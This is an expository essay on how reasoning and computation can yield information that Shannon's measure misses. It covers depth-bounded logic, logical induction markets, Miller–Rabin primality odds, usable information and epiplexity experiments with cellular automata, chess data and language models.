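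For problems with *n* symbols, D'Agostino and Floridi bound the time needed to decide what follows at depth *k* by a multiple of

n^(2k+2)

Ignoring the constant multiple, a computer that takes a billion steps a second would need at most ten microseconds for a problem of 100 symbols at depth 0, a tenth of a second at depth 1, 17 minutes at depth 2, and nearly four months at depth 3. Each level proves things that the one below it can't, and only the whole infinite series covers all of propositional logic.

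Sudoku illustrates the difference. In an easy puzzle the digits already on the grid force the next one, while in a hard puzzle the player may have to pencil in a digit, follow the consequences and rub it out. D'Agostino imagines offering the player of a hard puzzle a bet on one empty cell that pays one euro for the right digit and costs a million euros for a wrong one. Any sensible player would decline unless there was time to solve the puzzle first. But by Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure declining would be irrational, because the starting digits determine the answer and so the player already has the information.

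### Why do we compute?

A physicist once asked the computer scientist Samson Abramsky how he could say that information increases in computation when Shannon's theory shows that it can't. Abramsky couldn't answer very convincingly at the time. His paper *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014) turns the challenge into a question that he thinks his field has hardly asked, which is why we compute. The obvious answer is that we run programs to find out things we don't know, yet a program and its input logically imply the output. Computation therefore raises the same problem as the scandal of deduction.

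Abramsky's answer depends on the difference between describing something and having it in usable form. "The quadrillionth digit of pi" describes exactly one digit, and someone with a program for calculating pi has all they need to produce it. Abramsky calls this implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge of the digit means having the numeral itself, such as 3 or 8. Computing turns implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge, which takes time and memory.

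Abramsky adds that much, and perhaps all, of the usefulness of computing comes from throwing data away, "getting rid of the hay-stack, leaving only the needle". An accountant who adds up ten thousand receipts gets a single total, from which nobody could reconstruct the receipts. By Shannon's measure, the addition has only lost information. The loss is useful because the accountant needs a single figure to compare with a bank balance.

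But "perhaps all" is too strong. Someone who factors the product of two primes discards no information, since multiplying the factors gives the product back. Their entire gain comes from having the factors in explicit form.

Abramsky regards the question as still open. He thinks that saying computation is informative because it is hard "seems to beg the question", since one first needs to understand what the inference does for the person who makes it. The number of steps in a calculation measures the work it took to get the answer, but not how useful the answer was to that person.

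### Solved, or moved?

The contradiction in the original puzzle is resolved, because Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theorem is about which possibilities the premises exclude, while Ann's discovery is about what she can act on. The harder problem of how much a real reasoner gains from a given piece of reasoning remains mostly unsolved.

D'Agostino and Floridi's account gives strange results for ordinary calculation. Multiplying two binary numbers is a long series of "and", "or" and "not" steps, each of which follows from digits already worked out. If someone writes this out in propositional logic, with premises for every step, the answer follows without any suppositions. The multiplication therefore has depth zero and counts as uninformative however long it takes, as would the 110-day calculation of pi. Working back from the product to the factors, however, generally does need suppositions about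 their digits. Abramsky reports Yorick Wilks's remark that some people want to go from left to right in 3 × 5 = 15 and others from right to left, so which direction brings new information seems to depend on the user. Virtual information captures one source of difficulty in reasoning, but not the difficulty that comes from length.

The account also does not cover most mathematics. De Araújo (2014), in *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity*, objects that it can extend at best to logic about the properties of single things, because it relies on measures of computational complexity that apply only where a procedure can settle every question. Such logic cannot express the relations between points and lines in Euclid's geometry. De Araújo proposes counting the changes needed to make a sentence true in a finite database and combining that count with the sentence's relevance. Other work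 drops the list of possibilities. *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026) bases its account of information on rules of inference, and shows how agents with a fixed ability to reason can solve puzzles about who knows what after public announcements without surveying every possible state of the world.

D'Agostino and Floridi's argument also relies on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Ann's proof would need its supposition even if that conjecture were false. But if someone found a fast procedure for recognising every valid inference in propositional logic, Wittgenstein would have been nearly right about that part of logic, and an inference's depth would no longer show that it was hard to find.

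Duncombe, in *The Scandal of Deduction and Aristotle's Method for Discovering Syllogisms*, questions Hempel and Hintikka's shared assumption that a deduction must deliver something new to be useful. Aristotle taught a method that begins with the conclusion. Someone who wants to argue that all biologists are scholars looks for a term that links the two and finds "scientist", which gives the premises that all biologists are scientists and all scientists are scholars. The conclusion isn't new to them, but they now have an argument for it.

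Mathematicians often prove things they already believe. A mathematician who was 95% sure of the Riemann hypothesis in October 2026 already had the idea, and the proof removed the remaining doubt. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver could never have had that doubt.

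## How can a reasoner be unsure of what follows from what it knows?

The laws of probability require a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows, a condition called logical omniscience. A mathematician who was 95% sure of the Riemann hypothesis in October 2026 had a sensible opinion that broke those laws. Statisticians and philosophers have worried about this conflict since at least 1950. They wanted a theory of what to believe before one has finished thinking. One of the most developed theories treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market.

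### Proofs that teach nothing

Ordinary probability theory has a rule for learning, but the rule does nothing when the thing learned is a theorem. Someone who learns E should change their probability for a hypothesis H to

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

If E is a theorem, the laws of probability already give it a probability of 1. "H and E" is then as probable as H alone, so the formula for P(H | E) gives P(H), which implies that nobody can learn anything from a proof.

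The best-known argument for obeying the laws of probability comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who argued that people whose probabilities break these laws will accept a combination of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Suppose Ben gives each digit a one in ten chance of being the 87,653rd digit of pi. He will then sell a ticket for 11 cents that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If it is a 7, he loses 89 cents in every logically possible world, since pi is the same in all of them, so by this argument he is irrational. Yet a bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that Ben doesn't to exploit him. Garrabrant and colleagues follow the philosopher Ellery Eells in finding this standard of rationality implausibly strong.

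*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. Savage objected that, to comply with ordinary probability theory, the person would have to calculate the digit even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Suppose the prize is a dollar for naming the right digit. A guess is worth ten cents on average and a calculated answer is worth the whole dollar, so it is worth paying up to 90 cents for the calculation. Ordinary probability theory can't express the value of calculating, because it assumes that the person already knows the digit.

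### Relaxing the laws

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker version of the laws of probability in 1950. Roughly, two equivalent statements need equal probabilities only once someone has seen that they are equivalent, so a person's probabilities may change through thought alone. Good later called these dynamic probabilities and applied them to chess. The rules of chess already determine whether White can force a win from a given position, but a program can reasonably give a more confident answer after searching a million continuations than after searching ten.

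Hacking changed the list of possible worlds instead. Under the Dutch book argument, a person is irrational if their bets lose in every logically possible world. In Hacking's version, they are irrational only if the bets lose in every world they haven't yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. Ben hasn't calculated the digit, so a world in which it is a 3 remains possible for him, and his ten-cent price is no longer a mistake. Calculation and observation then affect beliefs in the same way, by ruling out worlds.

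In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman worked out what a fully consistent assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences looks like, which is where a reasoner's thinking should end up. Every theorem has probability 1, every refutable sentence has probability 0, and if two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. No program can calculate such an assignment for arithmetic, because it could then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible. But a program might approach one over time.

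These proposals allow a reasoner to be uncertain about logic but don't determine how uncertain it should be. Under Hacking's rule, Ben could give the 7 a probability of 99% for no reason, provided the other nine digits shared the remaining 1%. A probability of 10% seems obviously better, but it is hard to explain why.

### Is this number prime?

Suppose a program prints a random 100-digit number and Ben reads every digit. No further observation can tell him anything relevant to whether the number is prime, but he still has to work out the answer, which an ideal reasoner would know at once.

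He starts from the prime number theorem, by which about one in ln N of the numbers near N is prime. For a typical 100-digit number, ln N is about 230, so the chance that it is prime is about 1 in 230, or 0.43%.

The last digit shows that the number is odd. Every prime of this size is odd, but only half of all numbers are, so the chance that the number is prime doubles to 0.87%. He then divides it by 3 and gets a remainder. Every large prime leaves one, but only two thirds of all numbers do, so the chance rises by a factor of 3/2, to 1.30%. Remainders on division by 5 and 7 raise it by factors of 5/4 and 7/6, to 1.63% and then 1.90%.

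Even if he continued until he had ruled out every prime factor below a million, the chance that the number is prime would still be only about 11%. To be certain, he might need to try all the primes up to about 10⁵⁰, which would take more than 10³¹ years at a billion divisions a second.

The Miller–Rabin test is much faster, because it looks for signs that a number isn't prime without looking for its factors. To test an odd number *n*:

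1. Divide *n* − 1 by 2 as often as possible, say *s* times, leaving an odd number *d*.
2. Pick a random base *a* between 2 and *n* − 2, and find the remainder when *n* divides *a* to the power *d*.
3. If the remainder is 1 or *n* − 1, the number passes. Otherwise square the remainder and reduce it again, up to *s* − 1 times. The number passes if *n* − 1 turns up and fails if it doesn't.

For 13, *d* is 3 and *s* is 2. With base 2, the first remainder is 8. Squaring it gives 64, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 13. That equals *n* − 1, so 13 passes. For 21, *d* is 5 and *s* is again 2. Base 2 gives remainders of 11 and then 16, so 21 fails and can't be prime, although the test doesn't identify its factors, 3 and 7.

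A prime always passes. If *n* is prime, then *a* raised to the power *n* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and *n* − 1. The repeated squaring can therefore reach 1 only from one of those two. A composite number can pass by chance, but Michael Rabin proved that it does so for at most a quarter of the bases, so each pass multiplies the odds that the number is prime by at least four.

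After the divisions, Ben's odds in favour of a prime are 0.019 to 0.981, or about 1 to 52. Twenty passes multiply these odds by at least 4²⁰, which is about 1.1 trillion, raising them to more than 21 billion to 1.

| What Ben has calculated | Chance that the number is prime |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43% |
| It is odd | 0.87% |
| 3 doesn't divide it | 1.30% |
| 5 doesn't divide it | 1.63% |
| 7 doesn't divide it | 1.90% |
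| It passes one round | at least 7.2% |
| It passes five rounds | at least 95% |
| It passes ten rounds | at least 99.995% |
| It passes twenty rounds | at least 99.99999999% |

A laptop does all of this in a fraction of a second. The random bases by themselves contain no information about the number. Ben could also remove the remaining doubt by using a slower method that gives a proof for numbers of this size.

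These percentages are right, and they can be checked. About 1.9% of the 100-digit numbers not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 are prime. The weak point is Ben's starting figure, which assumes the number is typical. If he suspected that the program had multiplied two 50-digit primes, he should start much lower, and a few passes should raise his estimate less. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger uses the name "semi-rigorous" proofs for arguments that make a statement very probable without settling it. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on unproved statements and similarly concludes that judging how far to trust such proofs would involve some subjectivity.

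### A market in theorems

Ben got his starting figure from the prime number theorem, but most conjectures have no such convenient starting point. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a general standard for assigning probabilities to every sentence in a mathematical language.

"Logical Induction" treats a probability as a price. Each sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Every day the reasoner publishes a list of prices and has to buy or sell shares at those prices. A program that proves theorems, called a deductive process, also adds to a list of settled sentences each day. On day *n*, for instance, this second list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

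Each trader is also a program, which takes the history of prices each day and computes what to buy and sell. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Traders therefore get more computing time as the days pass, but not enough to prove everything themselves.

Many shares never pay out, because the deductive process may never settle the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A plausible world assigns true or false to each sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. If T₁, …, Tₙ are the trades up to day *n*, the values to consider are

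{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : any day n, any world W still plausible on day n }

A trader exploits the market if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit, which means the trader's possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits them, and a reasoner with such prices is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader has never had more than ten dollars at risk, and every later purchase earns a certain 50 cents. So the price can't stay at 50 cents in a market that meets the criterion.

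A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Say the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost five dollars. Once "A or B" is on the list, the twenty shares together are worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world.

It isn't obvious that any prices could satisfy all the traders at once. For example, a sentence could be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should then buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader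 has almost nothing to gain. They prove that this works for any deductive process.

### Ahead of the proofs

The criterion is stated only in terms of traders and profits, but it implies that every price eventually settles. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever, making at least 20 cents each time. The prices the market settles on also meet Gaifman's conditions, so a logical inductor that ran for ever would end up with perfectly consistent beliefs.

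Any slow program that lists proofs could eventually give every theorem a probability of 1, but logical inductors can also give theorems a high probability before they are proved. Take a program that runs for longer and longer on larger inputs and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms don't prove that it always will. Each sentence of the form "on input *n* the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but very slow to check. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches a dollar as *n* grows, even if the check will take a million times longer. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least five cents.

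They compare this to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one before proving it.

Some patterns are only statistical. If no efficient method can predict very distant digits of pi, a logical inductor's probability that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%, which was Ben's original estimate. That estimate is more than a matter of taste, because a trader could exploit anyone who kept pricing such bets at 99 cents.

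Garrabrant and colleagues proved a calibration theorem for logical inductors. If an inductor keeps giving probabilities near 80% to sentences that deduction can settle, and the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, then that proportion converges to 80%. The theorem would fail without the assumption of convergence. In their counterexample, a single unpredictable digit of pi decides the truth of a whole block of sentences, and each block is ten times longer than the one before. A reasoner who gives every sentence 50% is doing as well as possible but may find that nearly all of the last billion were true.

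### How long is the long run?

None of these theorems establishes when the good behaviour begins. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion. A logical inductor could therefore price "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents for the first billion days. This limits the criterion's practical use, because actual decisions are made on particular dates and the criterion can't certify any belief held on a particular date.

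The algorithm they construct is also extremely inefficient, and it cannot choose which questions to spend time on. They describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that its way of updating beliefs is "not very transparent". Both papers open with the question of how much Yitang Zhang's theorem on the gaps between primes should raise one's confidence that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs that differ by two, such as 11 and 13). The theory gives no figure, and two reasoners could both meet its standard and still disagree about twin primes for centuries.

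Some of the gaps are unavoidable. Gaifman wanted a reasoner's confidence in a general claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", to approach certainty as the reasoner checks each case in turn. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this for all such claims and also become consistent in the limit. If the claim about even numbers is true but the axioms don't prove it, the probability a logical inductor gives it will settle below 1, however many cases the inductor checks.

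MacFie also models markets in which traders have limited computing resources, so the idea doesn't depend on one construction. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related theory of choice, in which an agent keeps testing efficient strategies and follows those that yield the predicted rewards. The theory covers bets on digits of pi and, like logical induction, concerns the long run.

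### Is deduction just another source of data?

Someone who doubts that thought alone can teach anything could reasonably reply that a logical inductor may only be learning from data supplied by the deductive process. New theorems arrive every day, and the market adjusts its prices to them much as a weather forecaster adjusts to new readings.

The description of the learning is fair, but these data needn't come from outside. A deductive process is by definition a program, which a reasoner can store and run. A computer sealed in a room with the axioms, the theorem prover and the pricing algorithm on its disk would produce exactly the same prices. In Shannon's terms, the stream of theorems has zero entropy for anyone who has the disk. The weather forecaster can't generate the data this way, because no program on the disk determines tomorrow's readings.

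The reply is stronger if other people supply the theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing the deductive process as mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. A reasoner who can read the database but can't check the proofs relies on testimony.

The market in this reply also needs a deductive process that settles bets independently of what the traders think, and for mathematics that process can be a program. If the process proved nothing, prices would only have to be consistent with the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and no amount of trading would favour a true theorem of arithmetic over its denial. If it started from false axioms, prices would converge just as smoothly on falsehoods.

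Logical induction therefore supports the claim that thinking can change a rational person's beliefs in a way that isn't arbitrary. In the long run the beliefs move towards what the axioms imply, and they often get there before a proof is found. Ben's calculation shows the same thing within a second, but only for a question where mathematicians already had a good theory of the odds.

The same market also treats the covered coin differently from the digit of pi. Suppose someone adds the sentence "the coin landed heads" to the language, with no axiom that bears on it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price settles strictly between zero and a dollar. So the price of heads will never settle at zero or a dollar, however long the market runs, while the price of "the quadrillionth digit is a 7" eventually will.

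## Can the information gained by computing be measured?

A logical inductor changes its beliefs by computing, but its prices don't measure how much it has learned, and the gain is zero by Shannon's measure. Since the 1980s, several researchers have tried to develop better measures that include a limit on computing time.

### Counting the steps

The physicist Charles Bennett published an early attempt at a measure, which he called logical depth, in 1988. A string's logical depth is the time a nearly shortest program for it takes to print it. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them almost at once. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it, and a program that contains the record only has to copy it out.

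Now take a table showing, for each of a million chess positions, who would win with perfect play. A short program could work it out from the rules by trying every continuation, but it would run for longer than the universe has existed. If no other short program is much faster, the table is deep, and anyone who receives it is spared an enormous amount of work. (Bennett allowed for nearly shortest programs because a program a few bits longer than the shortest may run far faster.)

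Depth measures how long a result takes to reproduce from scratch, not how much there is to learn from it. It also assumes that the short program is available, but someone who has only the string may be unable to find it. The output of a pseudorandom generator is shallow because the generator works quickly, but it looks like coin tosses to anyone without the seed. Finzi and colleagues object to depth and several related measures because none of them accounts for the observer's limited computing power.

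### An intercepted order

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the observer instead. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the observer can use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any method in V achieves after seeing X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it achieves without X. The usable information that X carries about Y is the difference:

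I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only straight lines, it is R², which measures how well a line fits, multiplied by a scaling factor. Suppose X is equally likely to be any whole number from −10 to 10, and Y is its square. The best straight line through these points is flat, so X is useless to an observer who can only draw lines. If X is squared first, a straight line fits perfectly.

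In Xu and colleagues' main example, a spy intercepts an encrypted order that tells an army either to attack or to wait, with equal probability. The army used RSA, a scheme that anyone could break by factoring a published number into its two primes. V is the set of programs that can read ordinary language but can't break codes. These programs can't determine which order was given until the message is decrypted. Shannon's measure gives one bit for both the encrypted and decrypted messages, because an observer with unlimited time could decrypt the order.

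| What the spy has | Shannon information about the order | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| The order in RSA | 1 bit | about 0 |
| The same order, decrypted | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The order under a one-time pad | 0 | 0 |

A one-time pad mixes the message with a secret random key of the same length, used only once. The result is statistically independent of the message, and Xu and colleagues prove that independent data never carry usable information, whatever methods V contains. So computing can make the RSA message usable, but not the message encrypted with a one-time pad.

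The choice of V matters a great deal. If the spy may use any fast program, one of the allowed programs has the army's private key built in and decrypts the order immediately. By the definition, the encrypted order then carries one usable bit, even though the spy has no way to find that program. Finzi and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues limit the time a method takes to run but not the time needed to find it.

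For a similar reason, usable information can't measure the discovery of a single fixed fact. Xu and colleagues require that an observer can always ignore X, so if some method in V can answer "7", V must also include one that always answers "7". If the quadrillionth digit of pi is a 7, that method already gives the right answer with no uncertainty, so the calculation again adds no usable information.

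### Structure and noise

Usable information measures how predictable something is. Finzi and colleagues designed a separate measure, epiplexity, for how much an observer has to learn in order to predict it. They start from the minimum description length principle, an older method for choosing between theories. Under this principle, a description of a dataset consists of a model and whatever the model fails to predict, and the best model makes the total description shortest.

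Finzi and colleagues add a time limit T. Among all programs that run within it, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average surprise of the data X under its predictions. The program must be able, within the limit, to give the probability of any possible dataset and to generate random samples. The two parts of the shortest description then get separate names:

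S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, the structure the observer has to put into a model. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

The bent coin, which lands heads nine times in ten, shows how the split works. Suppose a program for a fair coin takes 50 bits and one that also specifies the bias takes 100. For a thousand tosses, the fair-coin program gives a total of 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 bits, and the other gives 100 + 469 = 569. The second total is smaller, so the epiplexity is 100 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 469. For only 50 tosses, the totals are 100 and about 123 bits, so the fair-coin program gives the smaller total. More data can justify a more detailed model, so epiplexity usually grows with the size of the dataset.

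Pure noise has almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can treat every string as equally likely. The repeating sequence 010101… also has almost none, because a short program predicts it perfectly.

### A million bits from 256

Suppose a generator turns a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The generator's method is public, and only the seed is secret. By Shannon's measure, the output has 256 bits of entropy, because only the seed is uncertain. An observer with unlimited time could find the seed by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, a number with 78 digits.

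To a fast observer the same output has nearly a million bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast program that compressed the output would expose the generator:

1. Saving *t* bits on a string of *n* bits means giving it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so a program can do this for at most 2^(n−t) strings.
2. A truly random string therefore has at most a 2⁻ᵗ chance of being one of them. For a saving of 20 bits, that is about one in a million.
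3. If the generator's outputs allowed such savings noticeably more often, checking for them would be a fast test that tells the generator from real coin tosses. By definition, a secure generator passes every fast test.

Adding up over all the possible savings gives

n − 2 − nε < H_Poly ≤ n + c

S_Poly ≤ c + nε

where "Poly" stands for observers who run in polynomial time, ε is the tiny advantage that the best fast test might have, and *c* is a constant. With *n* at a million and ε negligible, the output appears to contain at least 999,998 bits of randomness and only a constant amount of structure. (The theorem concerns what happens as seeds grow longer, so these figures for one particular seed length are only an illustration.)

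A deterministic program has thus turned 256 bits of apparent randomness into almost a million. This is the clearest theorem showing that computing can create information, but the information is noise, and a reader would learn nothing from it.

### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata as evidence that computing can also create structure. These are rows of cells, each on or off, that change in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules.

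They ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers of many sizes to predict the final row from the starting row. Each starting row had already been through 1,000 steps, to get past the unsettled early patterns that a random row produces. They then estimated how much structure and how much apparent randomness 100 million tokens of final rows contained for an observer who had the starting rows.

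| Rule | What each cell does at every step | Apparent randomness | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite state to its left neighbour | low | low |
| 30 | Copies its left neighbour, but reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | maximal | none |
| 54 | Switches if at least one neighbour is on | medium | high |

The starting row determines the final row under all three rules, so by Shannon's measure the final row adds no information for someone who has the starting row. The programs are also about equally short. But the transformers' results were very different. Under rule 15, the pattern slides along the row, and the transformers learned this quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide, and the transformers kept improving as they trained for longer.

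These results are hard to read as measurements of epiplexity, because an ordinary program can carry out all 48 steps with only 3,072 cell updates, much less work than even a small transformer does to make one prediction. By the definition, the best program within the time limit should therefore be a few lines that apply the rule, which would mean almost no structure and no apparent randomness for any of the three rules. The experiment instead measures what a transformer learns when it has to produce the answer directly. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one kind of network as a source of error, but expect such errors to be too small to change the overall picture.

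Another of their experiments suggests that the error can be large. They ran rule 54 for 64 steps and had some transformers predict the last row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row first. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their estimated epiplexity rose as they trained. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models did better and the estimate fell abruptly, probably because those models had learned to apply the rule itself. An observer without enough computing power for a simple calculation can end up learning a substitute that looks like rich structure.

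Even so, the substitute isn't worthless. A biologist who can't simulate every molecule in a cell needs concepts that a simulation would not.

### Chess backwards

Finzi and colleagues also took a large collection of online chess games and wrote each in two ways, with the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. By Shannon's chain rule, the order can't affect the total:

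H(moves) + H(board|moves) = H(board) + H(moves|board)

The moves determine the final position, so a model that reads them first only has to keep track of the pieces. A model that reads the position first has to work out how the players could have reached it. With enough computing power, putting the position first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets, where the models probably learned only surface patterns.

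After some further training, the models that had started from the final position did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This is modest evidence that rearranging the same data, without adding games, can help a learner. It comes from one collection of games, and the advantage appeared on only one of two tests.

Finzi and colleagues can prove that the order of prediction matters for some mathematical functions. A one-way permutation maps each string to a unique string in a way that is easy to calculate but practically impossible for fast programs to undo. If applying one to a random string X gives Y, predicting X and then Y leaves less apparent randomness than predicting Y and then X. Multiplying primes is similarly easy to calculate but hard to undo by factoring the product.

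Finzi and colleagues also studied cases where a reader has to work out something the writer already knows. They quote Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher, on predicting the murderer's name at the end of a detective story. The author could simply choose the murderer and plant the clues, while the reader has to reason from them. In their experiment, a program made a table of the chances that each of eight symbols would follow another, and used it to generate sequences. Models that saw the whole table could look up the chances. When part of the table was missing, they also learned to estimate the missing chances from the sequence, which the generating program had never done. Epiplexity was highest when the models needed both methods.

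### Reading a training curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so in practice researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method needs only a record of the model's loss, which here is its average surprise at each new token. If a sender and a receiver train identical copies of the model, the sender can transmit each token at a cost equal to the model's surprise at that point. The total cost covers both the data and the trained model. Subtracting what the same data would have cost with the finished model leaves an estimate for the model alone:

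S_T ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

where Zᵢ is the *i*th token, Pᵢ is the model just before training on it, and P_M is the finished model. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on simple repetition it falls almost at once, so both leave very little area. Time-bounded entropy is the loss on fresh data multiplied by the number of tokens.

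This estimate isn't rigorous, because both description lengths are only upper limits on the shortest possible lengths, and the difference between two upper limits need not be a limit on anything. The argument also doesn't show that the implied program would finish in the time allowed.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) develop a more rigorous method in *Requential Coding*. A student model proposes its own training examples using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce, and a teacher that has learned from real data selects among them. The sender transmits only the teacher's selections, which takes few bits when the two models largely agree. The receiver can rebuild the student exactly from these selections. Adding up the disagreement between teacher and student over all of training gives an actual code length for the student, apart from small overheads. But Qiu and colleagues point out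 that this length never decreases, even when the student forgets something it learned earlier.

Finzi and colleagues found that the simpler estimate was usually several times larger than the other, though the two methods mostly ranked similar datasets in the same order. With their own method, Qiu and colleagues found little to learn in random or repetitive strings, a substantial amount in images, and the most in text. This result fits Finzi and colleagues' finding that more than 99% of the information in a collection of small images was random, and it may help explain why training on text gives models such broad abilities.

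Finzi and colleagues' formula for very large models gives about 11 gigabytes of structure and 330 gigabytes of apparent randomness for a trillion tokens of text. These figures come from the simpler method, so they may well overstate the structure.

### What the number leaves out

Epiplexity depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a bank's risk model that learns about crises from simulated markets. The simulations may contain a lot of structure for the model, but almost none for someone who has the simulator's code. This seems right for a measure of learning, but it means that no dataset has a single epiplexity.

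A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't fully measure how hard it is to find things out. When Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity, they count training time toward the limit. But the definition covers every program that runs fast enough, including one with a secret key built in. If an army encrypted thousands of orders with the same key, the best program would contain that key and decrypt them all. The definition would count the length of the key but not the centuries of factoring needed to discover it.

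The proofs also assume that one-way functions exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would establish that P ≠ NP. Even with that assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some sources of *n*-bit strings have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*. The logarithm only doubles when *n* goes from a million to a trillion, while their estimates for text grow far faster. They think there is probably no fixed limit on how much more structure a program's output can have than the program itself, but they haven't proved it. The theorem about generators shows only that computing can create apparent randomness.

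The measure also has no obvious application to a single discovery, because Finzi and colleagues define it for sources of data. They show that a natural version for individual strings fails, because one short program that runs any other program until a time limit can serve as the "model" for every string. All the real content then moves into the other part of the description. Epiplexity therefore seems better suited to a body of mathematics than to one proof. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post explaining the idea, discusses the set of all theorems that the proof language Lean accepts. A short program could list them by trying every text, but an observer with little time would probably need a much longer program that stored the most reusable results.

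Structure need not be useful either. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), Su, Potapczynski and colleagues call the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks "largely untested". They trained a small language model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average test scores, which is suggestive but rests on only five data points. Choosing training data for its epiplexity gave their larger model an average score of 43.3%, against 42.8% for the best rival method and 42.2% with no selection. With the smaller model, it beat the rival by only 0.1 points. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) constructs a case in which measures of this kind rank one dataset above another, but a model trained on the lower-ranked dataset does better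 at the task.

Structure that a model can learn also does not have to be true of the world. If a program wrote horoscopes by applying elaborate rules to the positions of the planets, a model could learn a lot from the horoscopes, but nothing it learned would help predict anyone's life.

### A contradiction or a new definition?

The data processing inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and it still holds when someone decrypts a message. The order carries one bit both before and after decryption. Xu and colleagues describe their result as "invalidating the famous data processing inequality", which is wrong if taken literally. Usable information is a different quantity, and the inequality doesn't always hold for it. When V includes every possible method, the two quantities are equal and the inequality holds again.

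The same is true of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. The generator's million bits have 256 bits of entropy for an observer with unlimited time and nearly a million for one limited to fast computation, and the two figures don't contradict each other. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) distinguish two quantities that they call epiplexity. One is based on description length under a computing limit. The other is the mutual information between an agent's state and the hidden structure of its environment. The data processing inequality limits this second quantity because the agent can learn about that structure only through data.

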